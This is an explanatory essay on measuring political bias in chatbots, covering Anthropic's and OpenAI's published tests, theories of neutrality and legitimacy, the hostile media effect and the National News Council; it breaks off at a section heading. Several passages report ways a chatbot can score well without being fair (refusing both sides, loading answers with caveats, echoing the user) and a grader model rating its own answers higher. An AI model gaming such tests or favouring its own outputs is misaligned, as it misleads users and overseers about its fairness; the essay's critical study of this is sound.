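# Why shared measures of AI political bias may struggle to gain legitimacy

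## What makes a measure of political bias legitimate

A measure of political bias is a method for judging whether a newspaper, website or chatbot treats competing political views fairly. Such measures are older than AI. Press councils have ruled on complaints about news coverage, rating firms have scored websites, and fact-checkers have graded politicians' claims. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now publish tests of whether their own models treat left and right alike. Whether anyone outside the companies accepts the results will depend partly on what the tests count as neutral, and partly on whether people who dislike a result have a reason to respect it anyway.

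### Three ideas of neutrality

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the Trump administration's 2025 tariffs are good for the United States. Voters disagree sharply. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say Trump's tariff policies will have mostly negative impacts* (2026), 40% of Republicans and Republican leaners expected the overall effect on the country to be mostly positive, and 26% expected it to be mostly negative. Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, 5% expected a mostly positive effect and 83% a mostly negative one.

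One way for the chatbot to be neutral is to treat both sides equally. It would present the case for tariffs (protection for domestic factories, leverage in trade talks) and the case against them (higher prices, retaliation) at equal length and with equal care, leaving the verdict to the reader. If a supporter asked for a speech in favour and an opponent for one against, it would write two equally good speeches. Even-handedness applies this idea to requests by requiring that people on opposing political sides get help of equal quality, depth and willingness.

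Another way is to follow the evidence wherever it leads. The average US tariff rate rose from 2.6% to 13% over 2025, and according to the New York Fed's *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (2026), American firms and consumers, rather than foreign exporters, bore nearly 90% of the cost. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026), in *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices*, estimated that about 26% of the tariff increase passed through to consumer prices. The two figures are compatible because the first includes costs that American firms absorbed. A chatbot that followed this evidence would tell the user that foreigners paid little of the tariff, even though that weakens an argument some supporters make. A chatbot aiming for equal treatment might instead have presented that argument respectfully. But the evidence can't settle the whole question, because import data cannot show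 whether a domestic steel industry is worth higher prices.

A chatbot could also aim for the midpoint between the parties, but that midpoint is hard to locate. In the Pew figures, the "mostly positive" share minus the "mostly negative" share is plus 14 for Republicans and minus 78 for Democrats. The midpoint between the two parties' voters is therefore minus 32, a fairly unfavourable view of the tariffs, and a chatbot that called their effects evenly mixed would be more favourable than that. The midpoint between the parties' leaders may be different, since ABC News' *Trump sticks with tariffs even as US voters turn against them* (2026) reports that voters have moved while the president has shown no sign of doing so. Any such midpoint also shifts when a party changes its mind, even if nothing about tariffs has changed.

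Researchers have often given chatbots political questionnaires and measured how far the answers fall from the centre of the scale, or from the spread of public opinion. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a large study of how people rate chatbot answers on divisive issues, points out that this work offers no argument that either baseline is neutral. The paper limits its own definition of neutrality to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and sets aside questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. This is sensible, but the tariff question shows how often users will ask about both at once.

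Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) go further in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, arguing that complete neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, because people's ideas of it are subjective and because bias enters through training data, algorithms and users themselves. They propose approximating neutrality instead, at the level of a single answer, one AI system's whole behaviour, or all the models in use. The choice of level changes what a tester has to examine. To judge whether a chatbot is even-handed on tariffs, for example, a tester needs to compare the speech it writes in favour of them with the one it writes against them. Across a whole country, several openly slanted chatbots might balance each other out, even though each would fail a neutrality test on its own.

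### Why a number cannot choose between them

Neutrality is a contested value, meaning that people dispute its correct application even when they agree on the facts. The idea goes back to the philosopher W. B. Gallie, whose *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) begins with two remarks about a painting. If one person says the picture is painted in oils and another says tempera, they agree on what the words mean and can settle the matter by examining the paint. But if they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may agree on every fact about the canvas, because their dispute is over the proper use of "work of art".

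Gallie set four conditions for a concept of this kind. It must express approval of some achievement, the achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity, and new circumstances must be able to change what counts as achieving it. He completed the definition with a fifth condition, that each party knows others use the concept differently, has some appreciation of their criteria, and maintains its own use against theirs. His examples were art, democracy and the Christian tradition, but fairness in political speech fits well enough. Calling speech fair praises it. Equal space, accuracy and distance from both parties all contribute to fairness, people rank these differently, and each new controversy raises cases that nobody had in mind.

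To show why such disputes last, Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles. One team relies on speed, others on direction, swerve or spin. The title goes to whoever plays best, with no points system or official judge. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everyone may admit that it is the "effective" champion, but supporters of the other teams still believe their own side plays better.

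A bias score can't settle a disagreement about what counts as bias, because testers must first decide what to measure and how much weight to give it. A chatbot that scores 95% for even-handedness has written similar answers for left and right in 95% of the cases the testers compared. The testers decided beforehand whether the answers should be similar when the evidence favoured one side. Numbers are still useful once people share a definition. For example, counting can show whether a chatbot refuses conservative requests more often than liberal ones.

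Gallie considered the objection that the supporters are simply confused, since one team aims at fast bowling and another at straight bowling, and that they ought to stop using one word for two things. He replied that the teams do compete for the same title if they all took their style from a common model, an earlier team whose play everyone accepts as the way to play the game. Political fairness may be similar, since people on both sides can usually name a judge or a reporter they consider fair-minded. It is less clear that they meet Gallie's fifth condition. Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate chatbot answers, some of which gave each side one short paragraph. Most people approved of these balanced answers, but on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower than for an answer written wholly from their own side. The researchers attributed large drops like this to people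 who objected to the other side appearing at all. One participant, who objected to equal treatment itself, wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

### Legitimacy and where it comes from

If no score can prove that one idea of neutrality is correct, a measure of political bias needs to be legitimate to people who prefer a different idea. A measure or a body is legitimate when people accept its judgments as rightful, even if they dislike a particular result. A football supporter who thinks the referee got a penalty wrong but still accepts the final score treats the referee as legitimate.

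The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates being accepted from deserving acceptance. In the descriptive sense, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe in it, whether out of tradition, faith in its leaders or trust in its legality. In the normative sense, power is legitimate when it meets a certain standard, whatever people believe. A sloppy measure of political bias can be widely trusted because nobody has looked into how it works, while half the audience for a careful one may reject it because they distrust the people who run it. Surveys and the behaviour of the rated party (the newspaper, website, platform or AI company being judged) are evidence of whether a measure is accepted, but someone has to examine its method to find out whether it deserves to be.

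The political theorist David Beetham took a position between the two. He held that power over people is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs". This standard is demanding for a measure of political bias, because its creators must justify it to both conservatives and liberals in terms that each group already accepts.

Scholars of the European Union have studied why people accept political decisions, because the EU makes binding rules at some distance from voters. Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from who had a say, through elections, representation and public debate. Output legitimacy comes from decisions that solve people's problems and serve the common good. In *On Democracy and "Public Interest" in the EU*, Moravcsik and Sangiovanni summarise his argument that the EU's legitimacy rests mainly on its results, and that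 this is normal because every advanced democracy hands some decisions to constitutional courts, central banks and prosecutors. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third source, which she called throughput, to cover the process between input and output. She judges it by efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to the people affected.

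Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that the three can only partly substitute for one another. Good results can make up for people having little say, and a strong say can make up for poor results, but even the best procedure can make up for neither, and bad procedure damages both. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal overshadowed the Commission's achievements and gave opponents of the EU another reason to call it undemocratic. She also warns that the virtues of procedure can conflict, as when more transparency makes it harder for officials to work efficiently.

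A company that publishes its test's questions and scoring rules improves the procedure and makes it harder for critics to suspect a rigged result, but if Schmidt is right, this openness will earn it little trust beyond that. A central bank can also gain legitimacy from its results, because people can check whether inflation fell and most of them agree that runaway inflation is bad. A measure of bias can't rely on results in the same way, because a good result is a correct verdict about fairness, and people with different ideas of fairness will disagree about which verdicts were correct. Who had a say in the measure therefore matters more than it does in Scharpf's account of the EU. The comparison has limits, since Schmidt was writing about an institution whose decisions are binding, and a rating that everyone is free to ignore may need less legitimacy.

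### The hostile media effect

Even if everybody agreed on what neutrality meant, another obstacle would remain, because committed people on both sides tend to see the same coverage as biased against them. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, after an experiment that Vallone, Ross and Lepper reported in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985).

The researchers started with a telephone survey of 160 registered voters, three days before the 1980 presidential election. Two thirds thought the media had been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. The researchers then asked supporters of Carter and Reagan to rate particular articles and found no such pattern, apparently because few of them still cared much about the election. So they turned to a subject that aroused stronger feeling, the massacre of civilians at the Sabra and Chatilla refugee camps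 in Lebanon in September 1982.

In the study, 144 Stanford students watched the same six segments of American network news, 36 minutes in all, about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it. Of the students, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as mixed or neutral. They rated the coverage on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) through 5 (fair) to 9 (strongly biased in Israel's favour). The average rating was 2.9 among pro-Israeli students, 6.7 among pro-Arab students and 3.8 among the mixed or neutral group.

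Vallone and colleagues found two mechanisms behind the disagreement. The groups differed partly in their standards, because a viewer who is convinced that the truth lies almost wholly on one side will find a balanced report unfair to that side. They also differed over what they had watched. Pro-Arab students recalled 42% of the references to Israel as favourable and 26% as unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students recalled 16% as favourable and 57% as unfavourable. Each group expected the programmes to turn neutral viewers against its own side. When the researchers adjusted for these differences in perceived content, the gap in judgments of bias shrank but stayed large, so each mechanism contributed separately. In both camps, the students who rated their own knowledge highest saw the most hostility, so better-informed audiences may not complain less.

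The study had no independent measure of whether the coverage was fair. The neutral group's average was closer to that of the pro-Israeli students, but Vallone and colleagues declined to conclude that those students were right, because neutral viewers who knew more about the conflict placed the coverage about midway between the two camps. The sample was also small and came from one university, and the team had recruited some participants from partisan student associations.

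Later experiments support the finding. *The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020), a preregistered meta-analysis written as a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, combined 46 results from 23 studies in which opposing groups judged the same material. The groups' ratings differed by 0.67 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93), and tests found no sign of publication bias. Krismer criticised the statistics of an earlier meta-analysis that had reported a correlation of .296 across 34 studies, but that correlation converts to roughly 0.6 standard deviations, which is close to Krismer's estimate. The thesis covers both slanted and neutral material. When a report does lean one way, both groups may notice, but the group it leans against will still see a stronger tilt.

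Complaints from both sides therefore do not prove that an editor or a tester is fair. Committed partisans tend to complain about balanced work, but people on the favoured side of slanted work may also complain that it does not go far enough. Even a fair judge should expect complaints. Vallone and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that referees, family counsellors and labour arbitrators face accusations of bias however impartial they are. A body that rates news or chatbots is in much the same position.

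One side may also complain of bias more than the other. In the experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Right-wing media had already given "woke AI" a good deal of attention. When the researchers described the chatbot to participants as biased against their own party, suspicion rose in both parties and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. So when one side complains more, the cause may be a real slant in the answers, what people have heard about them, or both, and the complaints alone are not enough to tell which.

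### What to ask of each standard

It makes sense to assess a measure's legitimacy by how people built it and how they use it, because neither a score nor a count of complaints can establish legitimacy. Five questions cover most of what has mattered in practice.

The legitimacy of a measure of political bias depends partly on who sets the standard, who funds the measure and who applies it. Whoever writes the rules chooses, often without saying so, whether to judge answers by equal treatment of political sides, by the evidence or by closeness to the political midpoint. The choice becomes a public dispute when a rule worded the same for everyone gives one political side worse scores on average. People may suspect leniency if the rated party funds the measure, and an agenda if a government or political donor does. Professional staff, a politically mixed panel, the general public and an AI model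 that scores other models' answers will all make errors when they apply the standard, but different people will trust each of them.

The remaining questions are what the rated party can do about a verdict and what consequences a bad one has. The party may have a right to reply, to appeal, or to correct the fault and ask for a new rating. If it can instead walk away, the standard binds only those who already agree with it. A rated party can ignore a bad verdict that has no consequences, but a newspaper that could lose advertisers, or an AI company that could lose a government contract, has good reason to contest the standard as well as the score.

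## The open tests published by Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in chatbots. Each company wrote its own standard, ran the test itself and graded the answers with one of its own models. OpenAI's test, from 9 October, scores answers one at a time. Anthropic's Paired Prompts, from 13 November, compares the answers a chatbot gives to requests from opposing sides. Anthropic also released its questions and grading instructions so that anyone could run the test. It said in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that it wanted to work with the rest of the industry on "a shared standard for measuring political bias".

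### How Paired Prompts works

Anthropic had been comparing Claude's political answers by hand since February 2025. The automated version of this comparison uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. Anthropic's researchers drew 150 topics from 60 broad categories, such as abortion, police reform and education policy, and combined each topic with nine types of task. The prompts in each pair set the same task from opposing political sides. For example, one might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of Democratic health policy, and the other for one in favour of Republican health policy. Other tasks include telling a funny story that argues a position, finding research that backs it, and saying whether the chatbot would support it.

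The chatbot answers each prompt separately, and a grader model (an AI model that scores another model's answers using written instructions) then reads both answers. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. According to Anthropic's public repository for the test, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader decides whether answer A is better, answer B is better, or the two are similarly helpful. It compares arguments and opinions on evidence and persuasiveness, stories and jokes on originality, execution and how engaging they are, and explanations and analysis on comprehensiveness, clarity and accuracy.

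The grader is a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the testers can see the probability it gives to option C, "similarly helpful". If that probability is above 0.5, the pair counts as even-handed. The headline score is the percentage of pairs that pass, so a pair at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.99.

Two more scores apply to individual answers. For refusals, the grader rates each answer from 1 (does what the user asked) to 5 (declines and offers nothing else). For opposing perspectives, it rates each answer from 1 (makes a confident one-sided case) to 5 (has so many caveats that its position is hard to find). The testers add the grader's probabilities for 4 and 5, apply the same 0.5 cut-off, and average the results across the pair.

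The refusal score matters because a chatbot can treat both sides alike by helping neither. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots in 16 languages, adapts Anthropic's grading instructions and prints the adapted version in full. Under that version, declining both requests is fine, so a chatbot that refused every political request would score 100% for even-handedness.

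Because Paired Prompts tests equal treatment, it can penalise a chatbot for following the evidence. Its criteria include accuracy for explanations but not for arguments. An honest essay arguing that Americans paid for the 2025 tariffs will have stronger evidence than one arguing that foreign exporters did, so the grader may mark the pair as biased.

The headline score also doesn't show which side a chatbot favours. A chatbot that scores 95% has failed on about 68 of the 1,350 pairs, and a failure counts the same whichever side got the better answer. Those failures could be evenly split or could all favour the left, and a suspicious conservative would want to know which. Anyone who runs the test can work this out from the grader's choices.

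### The first results

Anthropic tested six models. Some of them ran with a system prompt, a set of instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts.

| Model | Developer | System prompt | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | xAI's own | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Anthropic's own | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Anthropic's own | 94% |
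| GPT-5 | OpenAI | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Meta's own | 66% |

Anthropic treated the four highest-scoring models as roughly equal. Two rival models scored higher than Anthropic's own, which makes it harder to argue that the company rigged the test. The comparison was still uneven, because Anthropic had recently added instructions on political even-handedness to Claude's system prompt, while GPT-5 ran without any system prompt. Anthropic acknowledged that system prompts can change the results noticeably, so some of Claude's lead over GPT-5 may come from this difference.

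The scores for opposing perspectives were 46% for Claude Opus 4.1, 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Grok 4 and 31% for Llama 4. (Anthropic first gave Sonnet's figure as 28% and corrected it eleven days later.) Anthropic counts a higher figure as better, but it isn't obvious how many caveats a persuasive essay should have. Averaging across each pair also hides whether a chatbot adds caveats to only one side. Refusals were rare, at 9% for Llama 4, 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and close to zero for Grok 4.

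Anthropic listed several limits of its test. It mainly covers current American politics and looks at one answer to one short prompt, so it would miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation. Every pair of prompts has equal weight, regardless of how much the public cares about the topic. Results can vary between runs. Anthropic also said that more models would fail a test with more criteria, and that it had looked for a "happy medium" between a thorough test and an achievable one. A score of 95% therefore depends partly on how strict Anthropic chose to make the test.

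People also use chatbots differently from the way the test does. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on the company's analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Uses included following the news, researching policy, learning about candidates and dealing with government services. Many of the test's prompts ask the chatbot to argue for one side, but a chatbot could argue both sides equally well and still slant its summary of the day's news.

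### Why agreement between graders is not evidence of fairness

To address the objection that Claude was grading its own work, Anthropic had two other models, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5, grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 about even-handedness on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

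These figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. If two graders each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they would agree on 82% of them by luck (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 0 when graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored 0.55, a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Anthropic describes this as moderate and warns that the lopsided sample inflates the raw percentages. For the opposing-perspectives score, the researchers also lowered Claude's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 to match GPT-5 better, so some of the agreement on that score comes from the adjustment.

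Even perfect agreement would show only that the instructions are clear enough for different models to apply them in the same way. Two driving examiners who trained from the same manual will usually pass the same drivers, even if the manual leaves out motorways. Claude and GPT-5 used the same written criteria and probably learned from much of the same text. If both find a certain kind of argument more persuasive than conservatives or liberals do, their scores will agree because they make the same mistake.

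Anthropic presented the lower human figure as a sign that models are more consistent than people. But when a value is contested, human disagreement may be the most useful thing a test could record. Vallone and colleagues found that partisans who watch the same news report remember it differently, and conservative and liberal graders might likewise disagree systematically about which pairs are even-handed. Anthropic did not break down the human results by the graders' politics. A single verdict from a model is convenient, but someone still has to show that both sides would accept it.

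The graders also disagreed about what even-handedness means. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude and GPT-5 differed most when grading Llama 4. Claude failed pairs of answers in which one was pleasant and neutral but never did what the user asked, or in which one side got a noticeably better argument, but GPT-5 sometimes passed them.

Amayuelas and colleagues found a wider gap when they had three models from different companies grade the same 2,419 pairs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of them even-handed and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini 97.2%, and agreement between the two was low (kappa 0.28). That 11-point difference is larger than the gap between first-placed Gemini and fifth-placed GPT-5 in Anthropic's table. The researchers checked twelve of the disputed pairs by hand and agreed with Gemini on eleven. GPT-5.4 mini had tended to count any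 substantial text as help, even when the chatbot listed the arguments a user wanted but rebutted each one. The third grader, Cohere's Command A, rated its own answers 12.9 points more even-handed than the other two graders did. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini did not favour their own answers, so self-grading does not always inflate scores, but testers have to check for it.

### OpenAI's test of single answers

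OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that starts from the way people phrase political questions. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, which the company took from party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal question asks why America is "funding racist border militarization", the neutral one asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

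The grader, GPT-5 thinking, reads each answer and looks for five kinds of bias:

- user invalidation, such as putting the user's words in scare quotes
- user escalation, which means echoing and amplifying the user's political stance
- personal political expression, when the chatbot presents a political opinion as its own
- asymmetric coverage, which means stressing one view where several are legitimate and the user did not ask for only one
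- political refusals, when the chatbot declines a political question without a good reason

The grader then gives an overall score from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI's researchers also wrote example answers to show what objectivity should look like and used them to check the grader, but even these answers did not score zero.

OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias in answers to charged ones. Its older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The models may lean left, or the liberal questions may have been more provocative. Without the full set of questions, outsiders can't tell whether the liberal and conservative ones were equally charged.

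The most widely quoted figure came from real use. OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. "All responses" includes recipes, homework and computer code. If politics made up 5.75% of ChatGPT's responses, as it does of Claude's American conversations, then 0.01% of all responses would equal roughly 0.17% of the political ones, or one in 575. That is still low, but 17 times the published figure. The estimate also depends on what counts as a sign of bias. Since even the model answers scored above zero, OpenAI presumably used some cut-off, but it did not say what it was.

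OpenAI published its definitions of the five kinds of bias, ten sample questions, some graded answers and charts of its own models' results. It did not release the full set of questions or the complete grading instructions; the published version has "[...]" where the instructions for each kind of bias should be. It also did not score any rival's models. Other researchers can build a similar test from its ideas, but they can't check OpenAI's numbers. By contrast, anyone can download, reuse and alter Anthropic's questions and grading instructions under a Creative Commons licence.

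### One pair of answers, two verdicts

The two tests can score the same answers differently. For example, one user might tell a chatbot, "Foreign countries have robbed us for decades. Aren't tariffs finally putting that right?" Another might write, "Tariffs are robbing working families. Isn't it time to scrap them?" The chatbot agrees with the first that foreigners have been robbing America, says it personally thinks tariffs are overdue, and writes three lively paragraphs about factory jobs. It agrees with the second that tariffs are robbery, says it personally wants Congress to repeal them, and writes three equally lively paragraphs about prices.

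Anthropic's grader should pass this pair, because both users got help of similar quality, with similar evidence and persuasive force. The pair would do badly on opposing perspectives, but that is scored separately and doesn't lower the headline figure. OpenAI's grader should mark down both answers, because each amplifies the user's anger, states a political opinion as the chatbot's own, and leaves out the other side when the user hadn't asked for a one-sided case.

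Now suppose both users ask for a speech. The supporter of tariffs gets a stirring one with good statistics, and the opponent gets a competent but dull one. OpenAI's grader would probably find little wrong with either, because the chatbot offered no opinion of its own and each user asked for one side. The unfairness shows up only by comparing the two speeches, as Anthropic's grader does.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, describes two shortcuts by which a chatbot can appear consistent. It can load every political answer with caveats, or it can adopt whatever framing the user brings, as in the first tariff example. The paper scores symmetry of tone and helpfulness separately because each shortcut does well on one and badly on the other. It also notes that OpenAI's test has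 no paired measure of helpfulness. A company that published only one of the two scores could appear fair even if its chatbot was not.

### Later scores and outside use

Anthropic has kept using Paired Prompts. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores also appear in Anthropic's system cards, which describe how it tested a model before release. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic attributes the higher score to fairer treatment of requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, reports in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair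 Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that three newer Claude models had reached 99% by October, and that it could not find how many pairs or which grader Anthropic had used.

Scores this high leave little room to tell good models apart. They are also hard to compare over time. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic explained that a small change to how it handled unusual answer formats had shifted earlier models' scores.

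Outside researchers have found the test useful, often after modifying it. Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's questions on newer models and got 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% for GPT-5.5, 82% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 53% for Grok 4.3. Anthropic had reported 96% for the earlier Grok 4. xAI's newer model may be much less even-handed, but Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as their judge, and their settings may have differed from Anthropic's in other ways too. Results from different laboratories may therefore not be comparable, even when they use the same questions.

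The same paper shows that training can easily raise the score. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding it for political consistency. Its score on Anthropic's test rose from 82% to 98%, higher than every leading model they tested, but it reached only 61.5% on their own measure of symmetrical tone.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, used Anthropic's test to study whether a model can learn fair behaviour from slanted examples. They wrote 3,240 new pairs of prompts in Anthropic's categories, generated answers in voices from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and trained a small Llama model on them. The original model scored 82% on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs. After ordinary training on the slanted answers, it scored about 50%. With the researchers' method, which labelled the slant of each example,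 it scored 64.8%. The sharp drop after deliberately slanted training is some of the better evidence that the test measures something real. However, Harris and colleagues warn that one Claude model wrote the training answers and another graded the results, so some of their method's gain may reflect a preference for a related model's style.

Amayuelas and colleagues kept Anthropic's criteria but replaced its questions. They graded 12,318 pairs of answers from 11 models on 14 topics, and judged 14.5% of the pairs uneven. The models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs passed. Uneven pairs favoured the side arguing for the policy or position about 11.5 times as often as the side arguing against it, and all 11 models leaned the same way. The "for" side is not always left-wing, since the topics include the military and national identity, but many American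 conservatives would see it as left-wing on the three worst topics. The researchers did not check the grades against human judgments, so the direction of the lean is better established than the exact percentage of uneven pairs.

Adoption by competitors would matter more for a shared standard, but it does not seem to have happened. No rival lab appears to publish its models' scores on Paired Prompts, and OpenAI has its own test. Competitors have reasons to hesitate, because Anthropic chose the topics and criteria, and its own model grades the responses.

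In April 2026 Anthropic named three outside groups that are helping with a broader review of how Claude handles free expression, including political conversations. They are The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University; the Foundation for American Innovation, which works on technology policy; and the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies ways to involve the public in decisions about AI. Anthropic does not say that any of them can change the test, veto a result or decide what counts as fair.

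### How the press and critics received the tests

Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that politicians from both parties had already called for proof that AI models were unbiased when the tests came out, and that companies did not know how to comply with a July executive order against "woke AI" in government. There is little sign that leading politicians have since endorsed or rejected either test.

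Journalists mostly interpreted the tests in light of that pressure. OpenAI had written that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction", but the trade site The Desk headlined its story *OpenAI wants to make ChatGPT less woke* (2025). Fortune's report *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) put Anthropic's announcement in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke" AI. A liberal reader could easily conclude from such coverage that the companies were trying to please one side. Fox News was more neutral, describing OpenAI's test as part of an effort to assure users that ChatGPT "doesn't take sides".

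Other reports questioned whether a company should judge itself. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that GPT-5 was more objective "at least according to the company's own evaluation", and that the test reflected OpenAI's internal definitions. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* reported rival models' scores alongside Claude's and repeated Anthropic's admission that nobody agrees on what political bias is.

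Some critics objected to the whole idea. In a commentary on the website of NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, one writer asked how anyone could identify an unbiased statement about culture and identity when Americans still argue about the causes of the Civil War. The writer also remarked drily that OpenAI had found the most bias in answers to liberal questions and planned to fix it.

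A conservative complaint came from the opposite direction. Ruiz (2026) wrote *Claude Plays Dumb on Alaska's Two Sullivans Scheme Before IPO* for NewsBusters, a site that looks for liberal bias in the media. Ruiz asked Claude which was dirtier, a Democrat endorsing a Republican or Democrats reportedly recruiting a candidate with the same name as a sitting Republican senator, and criticised it for not giving a definitive answer. But Anthropic trains Claude to hold back its own opinions on contested political questions, and OpenAI's grader would have penalised a chatbot for giving one. Both companies regard this reticence as fair, but Ruiz saw it as evasion, so a higher score on either test probably would not change his mind.

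## The National News Council in the United States, 1973 to 1984

The National News Council was a private body that heard complaints about the accuracy and fairness of national news coverage. It opened in August 1973 and closed in March 1984. Charitable foundations set it up, although press councils are usually set up by the press itself. News organisations could choose whether to cooperate, and some of the most important ones refused. Rival AI companies can likewise choose whether to use Anthropic's test.

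### How the council worked

The council grew out of a period of bad relations between the press and the White House. Vice-President Agnew had attacked television news in a 1969 speech, and other officials had kept up the pressure. The Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation, brought together nine journalists and five members of the public to consider a response. In 1972 the Fund released their report, which recommended a national council. One member, the CBS News president Richard Salant, recalls in his memoir, *Salant CBS Battle for the Soul*, that the group was unanimous.

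The new council covered only organisations that supplied news to the whole country, such as wire services, news magazines, national newspapers and broadcast networks. Fisk (1973), in *News Council to Pursue Nixon's TV News Complaint*, reported that the Twentieth Century Fund and the Markle Foundation each paid a quarter of its costs, and eight other foundations paid the rest. The funding was for three years, at an average of $400,000 a year.

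The council began with 15 members, nine from the public and six journalists, according to Wikipedia's *National News Council*. Its first chairman was Roger Traynor, a former chief justice of California. The membership was politically mixed. A list in the Columbia Journalism Review (1979) includes William Rusher, publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review*, as well as an official of the United Automobile Workers and a lawyer from the National Organization for Women's legal fund.

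*Press Councils* (Ritter and Leibowitz, 1974), a law-review article in favour of such bodies, describes the National News Council's complaints procedure. A complainant first had to write to the news organisation. If the reply was inadequate, or none came, the council's staff investigated and could pass the complaint to a grievance committee. Both sides could bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the other side's witnesses. The council then published a written opinion. It had no power to demand evidence or to make anyone print its findings, so publicity was its only sanction.

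Complainants also had to promise not to sue for libel afterwards or take their case to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed broadcasters. Time's *Watchdog Without a Bite* (1984) explains that editors feared a verdict against them would encourage libel suits, while broadcasters did not want the council to prejudge cases that might go to the FCC. Ritter and Leibowitz considered the promise essential, because no editor would hand over evidence that might turn up later in court. But it made the council unattractive to anyone with a strong legal case. According to Time, most complaints came from people who were not satisfied with a letter to the editor but could not or would not sue.

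The council received 160 complaints in its first nine months. Its staff disposed of 132, and the other 28, all alleging bias or inaccuracy, went to the grievance committee. Many letters were trivial. One writer wanted the council to find out why an ABC anchorman sneered whenever he mentioned President Nixon.

*Time* reported that the council upheld, at least in part, about a third of the complaints it ruled on during its lifetime. *The Legitimacy and Moral Authority of the National News Council (USA)*, a later and more critical study, emphasises that the council ruled against the public in the vast majority of cases. The two descriptions may differ because the council sometimes upheld only a detail of a complaint. For example, when the director of a Florida children's home complained about CBS's *60 Minutes*, the council rejected nearly everything he said, agreeing only that CBS should have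 told viewers that an expert on the programme had also helped to research it.

The same study argues that the council broke its own by-laws by letting media members dominate. The 1979 list partly supports this, since nine of the 17 people on it worked in journalism.

### Conservative complaints and a ruling against ABC

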